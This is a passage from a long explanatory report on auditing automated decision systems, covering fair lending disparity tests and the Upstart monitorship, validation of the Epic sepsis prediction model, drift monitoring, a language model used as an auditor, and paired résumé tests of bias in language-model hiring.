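BISG can also overstate the gap. It is more likely to mistake a Black applicant for a white one in a mostly white district, and Black applicants there may have higher incomes than those elsewhere. Suppose the lender mislabels a quarter of its Black applicants and approves 85 per cent of that group, but only 65 per cent of its other Black applicants. The true approval rate for Black applicants is still 70 per cent, but the measured ratio falls to 0.85.

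Regulators accepted the method despite its limits. Black and colleagues argue that this acceptance gave lenders a reason not to collect applicants' own answers. Lenders have no comparable method for most other characteristics, including disability. One engineer said firms tested mainly for race and sex and had little interest in going further because regulators seemed content.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

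Lenders commonly calculate the impact ratio for decisions to approve or refuse credit. They often use the standardised mean difference for interest rates and scores. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If Black borrowers pay 21 per cent on average, white borrowers pay 19.5 per cent, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is 0.3.

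Beyond that, practice varies widely. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and classifies the model as low-risk if it would not widen the historical gap between groups. This resembles the calibration test that COMPAS passed, and a model can pass it while refusing one group far more often than another. Another lawyer's firm often runs no statistical test on models built from ordinary credit data, partly because the firm is not sure what it would change.

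When a test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model with similar performance and a smaller disparity. The most common method is drop-one analysis, in which modellers remove one variable, retrain the model, and repeat for the next. Several people told Black and colleagues that this no longer works for complex models, because other variables can make up for the missing one. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models with different settings and pick the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

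In a hypothetical example of why that tolerance matters, a lender with 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants must choose between two models.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,800 (60%) |
| Black applicants approved | 960 (48%) | 1,080 (54%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Share of approved loans that default | 5.0% | 5.2% |

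The alternative model's AUROC is about 1 per cent lower. A lender that tolerates a 2 per cent drop would accept the model, but one that tolerates no drop would reject it. The financial cost may be very small. The alternative yields about 102 more loans that borrowers repay and 18 more that default. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $6,000, the lender's profit of $3.7 million falls by about $6,000.

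The business side of the bank usually decides whether that loss is acceptable. The fair lending team advises, but an executive can reject its advice and accept the legal risk. The team often has to argue first with the staff responsible for model performance, and the resulting tolerance for lost performance is nearly always ad hoc. One vendor described modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in AUROC was meaningful. Another asked why lenders accept a 2.5 or 5 per cent drop in performance from drift before retraining a model, but refuse the same loss for fairness. The official commentary on the credit rule offered little guidance, since its test was only whether a less disparate method could "reasonably" achieve the business need as well.

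Many banks also keep data on race away from the people who build models, for fear that seeing it would amount to disparate treatment. A separate team runs the tests, and some banks don't let the modellers see the results, but tell them to change the model without saying what is wrong with it. One bank now gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who could run it 150 times might infer the demographic information. Black and colleagues think lenders overstate the legal danger, but fear of it leads lenders to avoid many of the methods that researchers consider most effective.

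### Why examiners mattered more than complaints

Financial regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the federal employment regulator mostly acts on complaints. Examiners can ask what tests the lender runs, and the regulator can move to formal enforcement if the lender does not fix a problem. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said these examinations shaped their work far more than the threat of lawsuits did. One lawyer said the bank searched for alternatives, and documented its searches, mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam.

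This makes sense because examiners can ask for results across all applicants, which no single applicant can see. The study does not measure whether examined lenders have smaller approval gaps than others, but lawyers, engineers and vendors gave similar accounts of why the work gets done.

Examination also encouraged paperwork. Regulators never specified how much accuracy loss was acceptable, and some lenders put most of their effort into memos that justified a disparity. An engineer described a large gap between showing that a bank is trying and actually wanting to find a better model. Because examinations are confidential, outsiders cannot tell which banks looked for better models and which mainly justified their disparities. The value of examinations also depends on what the regulator chooses to examine. Even before the 2026 rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main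 federal regulator of consumer credit, had said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias on statistical evidence alone.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an online lending platform, let outsiders examine its machine-learning model and publish much of what they found. The model approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors, partly from data about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar borrowers more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

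That December Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, posted by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required Relman Colfax to test for adverse impact on any protected group and for alternatives that would keep the model's predictive power. Upstart already had to test for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and report the results, as a condition of a 2020 letter from the CFPB. Before the monitor began work, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment to put colleges that mainly serve one racial minority on an equal footing with others on average.

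The monitor found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. For sex and age, it tried to predict each from Upstart's variables and scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged people who belong to the group with the share of the group that is flagged. The best score for sex was 0.748, against 0.649 for weighted guessing, a gain the monitor judged too small to matter. The best score for being 62 or older was 0.557, against 0.062 for weighted guessing. The variables clearly revealed age, but some still improved credit predictions within an age group, so the monitor concluded that they were not merely proxies. It recommended tighter caps on variables such as graduation year.

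In 2021 and early 2022, the impact ratio for Black applicants' approval rates was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for looking for an alternative. The public reports omit the exact ratio, although New York requires employers to publish such ratios. Differences in interest rates stayed below the monitor's threshold. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

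Relman Colfax then built many alternative models with different combinations of variables and settings, and focused on two. Upstart's error measure covers default and early repayment, and lower values are better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |
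| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's current model predicts every borrower correctly, which tilts the comparison in its favour. They also cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid. Model 2 predicted default practically as well as the current model. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

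The monitor based the acceptable amount of extra error on the uncertainty in the current model's own error. Upstart divides its data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on all the others. From five such tests, the monitor calculated that the average error could easily be 10 points higher or lower by chance. It treated any alternative within that range as good enough, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

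Upstart compared the models directly on the same data. Suppose the current model's errors in five tests are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 5 points higher each time. The averages are 500 and 505. Chance alone moves the current model's average by about 7 points either way, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But Upstart would reject it because it does worse in all five tests.

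Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is really less accurate, but with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. The monitor's range has the opposite weakness because it measures noise rather than cost. With the 15 or more tests that Upstart normally runs, the range shrinks to about 5 points, even though 5 points of error cost investors the same as before. Model 2 only just stays inside this range.

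The monitor also had evidence that small differences may not last. In an experiment with a simpler model, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had chosen which variables to drop partly using data that included those later loans, so this result should be read with caution.

Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead recommended its method for future updates. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and improved tests before each update, but refused the standard for accuracy loss. It proposed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities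 and steers the first toward reducing them. Citing cost, Upstart planned to use this method for disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the company's method worked.

Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But a lender optimises its existing model for its chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on that measure. The firm warned that even an elaborate testing programme could become "window-dressing" if the lender accepts only alternatives that score equally well.

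### Model validation under the 2026 guidance

Banks also check whether a model works, following guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They aimed the new guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

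Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. Validators first assess the model's design, assumptions and data. They then compare its predictions with what happened, for example by checking its calibration. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change. Validators need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank limits the model or watches it closely. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if its code is secret.

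These checks do not test for discrimination, but they affect the argument over whether a bank should adopt a less discriminatory model. Validators decide how far a model's performance may fall before the bank must act. A bank that tolerates a 5 per cent decline before acting will find it hard to argue that a 1 per cent loss is unacceptable when the aim is to reduce a disparity.

The regulators justify the new text by arguing that models differ in importance and that a bank should spend most effort on those that could do most damage. A model that sets terms for a large loan portfolio deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for stationery. The text also says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. This gives banks room to adapt, but it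 also weakens the position of a validator who wants to delay a profitable model. If validators are like the fair lending staff in Black and colleagues' interviews, their best argument is often what an examiner expects.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Federal Reserve describes both as novel and rapidly evolving, and guidance written for scoring models could fit them badly. For now, each bank has to choose its own controls for them. If a bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' documents and a conventional model to score the applicants, the guidance covers only the scoring model, even though an error in the summary could determine whether the loan is approved.

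### The removal of disparate impact from the credit rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July 2026, made a larger change. It states that the 1974 act does not authorise claims of disparate impact. It also restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, which Upstart had suggested during its dispute with the monitor as another way to help such borrowers.

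The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the act, which forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on listed grounds. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some other civil rights laws, but the bureau points out that those laws contain language about effects and this one does not. The Court has never decided the question for credit. The Federal Reserve relied solely on reports from Congress when it wrote the earlier rule in 1977. The law firm Winthrop says in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* that the change could reduce compliance and litigation risk for banks.

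Opponents of the change rely on the same history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the bureau has abandoned fifty years of consistent authority, including its own position under three earlier administrations. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The textual argument for the change is serious, but a regulator cannot rewrite a statute, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the act to cover disparate impact.

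Courts will now have to decide whether the rule is lawful. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit against it in October 2026. Lenders must still avoid disparate treatment, so they need to review variables and test for proxies. Mortgage lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards and personal loans, the search for alternatives has lost much of its federal backing. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk, because the results may show a disparity the firm then has to explain.

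States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its model for refinancing loans used the average default rate at each applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to set up fair lending tests and internal controls for its AI models. Her case was based partly on the state's consumer protection law, which the federal rule does not change.

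## A sepsis warning model in hospitals

A hospital sees what happens to every patient, whether or not the model gave a warning, so an auditor can count the model's missed cases as well as its false alarms. Employers and lenders, by contrast, seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Researchers have repeatedly counted both kinds of error for the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health record company Epic Systems.

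Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. The model reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a cut-off that the hospital has chosen.

Epic developed the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, with good reason. Clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, and the model came with software that 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems already used, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model was proprietary, and the main evidence that it worked was Epic's own information sheet,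 which gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The 2021 validation

External validation means testing a model on patients other than those its developer used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) did this using 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays involved sepsis.

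The AUROC was 0.63, so a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not only 63 per cent of the time. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the results per 1,000 stays were as follows (rounded to add up):

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

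The model flagged 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the patients it flagged, 12 per cent had sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Clinicians had already recognised most of the cases that the model flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis, about 5 per 1,000 stays, had not received timely antibiotics.

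Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between the two AUROC figures to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

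Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that a higher cut-off would reduce false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. It would, but it would also raise the share of missed cases above 67 per cent. It could not improve the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off.

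Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers cited the same number as evidence that the model added little. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one, and the study did not measure whether earlier treatment would have helped those 183 patients.

Later external validations of the first version also found that it ranked patients poorly and that its scores were badly calibrated. One of these, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), tested it in two county emergency departments.

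### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses a more clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on data from its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). To compare the health systems, they set each one's cut-off so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases. The last four rows below are approximate counts per 1,000 patients, calculated from their results.

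| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Cases caught | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Cases missed | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| Patients with a false alarm | 165 | 110 | 60 | 40 |

The original model, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every system and every cut-off. However, these figures leave out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis began in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The model caught 60 per cent of the remainder, or about 42 per cent of all cases there.

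The table also counts each patient once, although staff may receive several alerts about the same person. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of counting in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the version of the model without local training. The first method used one score per patient, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. The second method checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

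Suppose a patient's score stays high for 20 hours before sepsis begins. A count by patient records one success, but an hourly count records roughly the first 12 checks as false alarms because they fall outside the eight-hour window. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends heavily on the choice of window, since a warning nine hours ahead could still be useful.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it substantially reduced the number of alerts. In the Boston data, however, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. A hospital should therefore count the true warnings it would lose before adopting a muting rule.

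### Local validation

A hospital can test the model on its own patients by running it silently. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, trained the new version on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, then recorded its scores for 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

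To decide what counted as sepsis, the team first tried three established definitions on the same scores. Sepsis-3, common in research and used to train the model, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. A definition based on federal quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and 0.94, and one designed for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and 0.85. A hospital that picks its definition after seeing such results can pick the one with the highest AUROC.

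The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About 68 per cent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. This figure is more useful to a hospital that wants help with its sicker patients, because many easy comparisons with low-risk visits raise the overall figure.

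### Choosing the cut-off and checking calibration

Wong and colleagues needed cut-offs between 14 and 37 to reach the same sensitivity at different health systems, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. Dutta and colleagues considered a cut-off of 9, which gave the best balance between sensitivity and the false positive rate. That cut-off would catch about 24 of 29 sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters and raise about 187 false alarms.

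That choice of balance contains a hidden value judgement, because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity about the same weight as one point of the false positive rate. With 29 patients who have sepsis and 971 who do not, one missed case counts about as much as 33 false alarms. A hospital might accept that ratio if a nurse can check a patient in two minutes, but not if every alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics. Staff also need enough time to respond to all the alerts that the cut-off produces.

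Clinicians can use the score to rank patients, but they need local data to translate it into a risk of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk, and the positive predictive value did not exceed 50 per cent at any cut-off. They tested calibration by dividing patients into ten groups by score and comparing each group's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with its actual sepsis rate. The average gap for Sepsis-3 was 5 percentage points, which is larger than the overall sepsis rate of 2.9 per cent. A model that gave every patient a 2.9 per cent risk would have a smaller gap.

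### Whether the alert comes before treatment

An alert has little value if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a clinician had ordered them. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamran and others in which that model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment.

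To check timing, an auditor finds the first sign in the record that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, and discards all later scores. The revised model did much better on this check, with its AUROC at the four health systems falling only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it detected, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians reacted.

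The result from Mass General Brigham is less clear. Discarding scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, and the paper concludes that performance did not degrade significantly. But discarding scores after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is large enough to take seriously, but it is hard to interpret because a measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that this step also changed the mix of patients.

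Even a timely alert may not help patients. Neither study measured whether the revised model reduced deaths. One before-and-after study of the original model reported 44 per cent lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital, but Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly prone to bias. It identified patients through billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the count.

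### Error rates in subgroups

Wong and colleagues compared AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond what they expected from each group's sepsis rate. However, AUROC can hide a difference in who receives alerts, as shown by the results by age in Boston, where all patients had the same cut-off of 25.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Cases caught | Others with a false alarm |
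|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 1% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 32% |

The model has its highest AUROC in the youngest patients, but it misses nearly two-thirds of their sepsis cases. Their scores are usually low, so even those who are becoming ill often stay below the cut-off. In the oldest group, it catches more cases but wrongly flags almost a third of the patients without sepsis.

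Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue that the missed-case rate, measured at a fixed alarm rate, should take priority in sepsis because delay can kill. They test an audit procedure on simulated patients with built-in disparities to examine when a finding of "no significant difference" means that a group is treated equally and when it means only that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

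The answer depends largely on the number of people in the smallest group who have the disease. The paper estimates the smallest gap that a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

In this formula, p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases in the smallest group. In the simulations, the gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The formula is only a rough guide, since for some characteristics the gaps were significant in every disease despite being smaller than the minimum it gave. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside each result.

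The same calculation applies to the Boston study, which describes the model's performance as similar across racial groups. The model caught 63 per cent of sepsis cases among white patients and 60 per cent among Black patients, but only 77 Black patients had sepsis. With p at 0.6 and n at 77, the formula gives 22 points as the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. The formula assumes that both groups are equally small, and allowing for the 775 white patients with sepsis lowers the figure to about 16 points. The study could therefore have missed a real gap of 10 points.

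*KAISEN* also tested a tool meant to identify the cause of a disparity. The tool was right in all 144 standard cases. When the researchers pointed it at the wrong data columns, it identified the true cause in none of the 48 cases and reported no material disparity in 36 of them. Its output gave no sign of the mistake. Among the attempted repairs, separate cut-offs for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 trials, while recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in only 19. Separate cut-offs require the hospital to use group membership in care decisions, which raises legal and ethical questions.

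### Drift

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) explains that a change in the mix of patients could have made the model less accurate, but that even correct alerts can overwhelm staff when many patients are seriously ill.

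Hospitals therefore need to track several measures. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC each week and found no drift in just under six months. But if every score rose by 10 points, the AUROC would stay the same while the number of alerts rose sharply. A weekly count of alerts would detect the increase, and a calibration check would show whether the patients' actual risk had risen too.

An automatic monitor can add up changes that are too small to be convincing on their own. The monitor in *KAISEN* tracked the gap in error rates between insurance groups in successive batches of 1,200 patients. After each batch, it added the excess over the normal gap, minus a small allowance for noise, to a running total that could not fall below zero. For example, if the normal gap is 20 points, the allowance is 0.5 points and the alarm sounds at a total of 31, a gap of 25 points adds 4.5 to the total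 with each batch. The alarm then sounds after seven batches, or 8,400 patients.

At its standard setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 simulated changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm threshold that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another, so each hospital has to set its own using data from a period when the model was working normally.

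### How treatment corrupts the ground truth

Once staff act on a model's alerts, patient outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without the model. The model flags 100 patients, including 30 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 60 per cent and its positive predictive value is 30 per cent. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 12 of them. The records now show 38 cases, of which the model flagged 18, so its sensitivity appears to be 47 per cent and its positive predictive value 18 per cent. The hospital might switch off the model because of these lower figures, even though its alerts helped staff prevent 12 cases.

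Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show in simulations that this error grows as a model becomes more successful. They propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (change in the sepsis rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowered the sepsis rate by 0.012 and flagged 0.10 of patients, so the corrected value is 0.18 + 0.012/0.10, or 0.30. A hospital cannot observe the change in the sepsis rate, so it has to estimate how well early treatment works. That estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

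A hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This gives cleaner data but is hard to defend once doctors rely on the alerts.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 infers infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to place those orders can help turn a doubtful case into a recorded one. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treats are never counted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but are partly reassured because sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and the old model had already been producing alerts. Stable rates are weak evidence, though, because prevented cases and extra recorded cases could cancel out. In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, no clinician saw the scores, so the model could not have prevented cases or added recorded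 ones.

### Can a language model find the flaws?

An auditor with only black-box access can still test how a clinical model responds to invented patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk of one subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. Most of the flaws were large. In the subgroup cases, for example, a predicted risk of 50 per cent was lowered to 27 per cent.

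The language model audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws or seeing any patient outcomes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of the 24 flaws and missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, such as a slight step in a model built from decision trees. For 15 per cent of the checkable reports, the researchers could not find the problem described. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem.

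The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. That ranking would help a reviewer who knew that a model was faulty, but it would not help much in deciding whether one was, because the clean models had lists too. The first problem listed for a clean model passed the check in only 6 of the 21 runs.

A conventional script found all 24 flaws, with no failed reports. The people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, but its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well the model would find an unanticipated one. This type of audit also could not have discovered the original sepsis model's low AUROC, because measuring it required the outcomes of real patients.

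### What an old audit is worth after an update

After Epic replaced its model, the 2021 figures no longer applied to hospitals that switched, but they remained relevant to organisations that kept the original. Later auditors also used the 2021 audit to decide what to check, and the 2026 studies repeated its checks on timing and alert burden. Because the new model is trained locally, each hospital's version is slightly different, so a good result at Emory does not validate the version in Michigan.

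The most direct way to judge an update is to run the old and new models on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did, but such comparisons can still mislead. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) simulated audits of whether an update had reduced the disparity between groups. Methods that reached a conclusion more often were not consistently more reliable. Some gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, including false findings that disparity had fallen. An auditor should therefore test how often a method is wrong as well as how often it reaches a conclusion.

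Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study which updates to a model would leave an audit's result valid. In their framework, the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might adopt next. The auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate the difference in selection rates between two groups, then identifies which possible replacements would keep that difference within a margin ε.

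The number of decisions the auditor needs grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin ε requires about four times as many. It also grows with the variety of ways the permitted models can treat the two groups. If the owner may switch to a model of unlimited complexity, no sample is large enough. Auditors therefore have a reason to ask developers to limit future updates in advance.

The guarantee covers only the property the auditor measured, and neither a difference in selection rates nor an impact ratio measures accuracy. Ajarra and Basu extend their framework to prediction error. A hospital would need at least that extension and a separate check on missed cases.

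Audit results can go out of date when a model's provider controls its updates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studied language models that assess start-up pitches and found a premium for elite education in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. A bias that widespread may well survive an update, but its size may change. Mass General Brigham kept its sepsis model's version, training settings and calibration fixed throughout the test, so its results describe one identifiable model. A hospital that later retrains the model needs to repeat the silent test.

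## Language models that rank job applications

An employer can give a language model a job advertisement and résumés and have it score, rank or reject each applicant. A paired test can show whether the model reacted to race or sex or to something else in the résumés, which an impact ratio cannot show. The auditor makes two versions of one résumé that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and gives both to the model. If the model selects only one version for interview, the difference is due to either that signal or chance, so the auditor repeats the comparison with many résumés. The test needs only black-box access to the model, not data on the race or sex of real applicants.

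Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, summarise two well-known experiments. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively white names got 50 per cent more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and in 2022 reported a gap of 1.6 points between applications to the same employer. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names might become suspicious, but a language model normally handles each request separately, so an auditor can resend the same text with only the name changed, thousands of times at little cost.

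### The tests of 2024

In 2024 Bloomberg reporters tested GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, they put demographically distinctive names from public records on equally qualified résumés and asked GPT to rank the candidates for one of four jobs at Fortune 500 companies. For a financial analyst job, GPT ranked Asian women's names first more than twice as often as Black men's. For a human resources job, it favoured women's names. The reporters found no single direction of bias across the four jobs.

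*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) also reports that in Bloomberg's test, Black women's names came first for a software engineering job only 11 per cent of the time. That figure should be compared with an equal share, which would be 12.5 per cent if each ranking had one candidate from each of eight groups.

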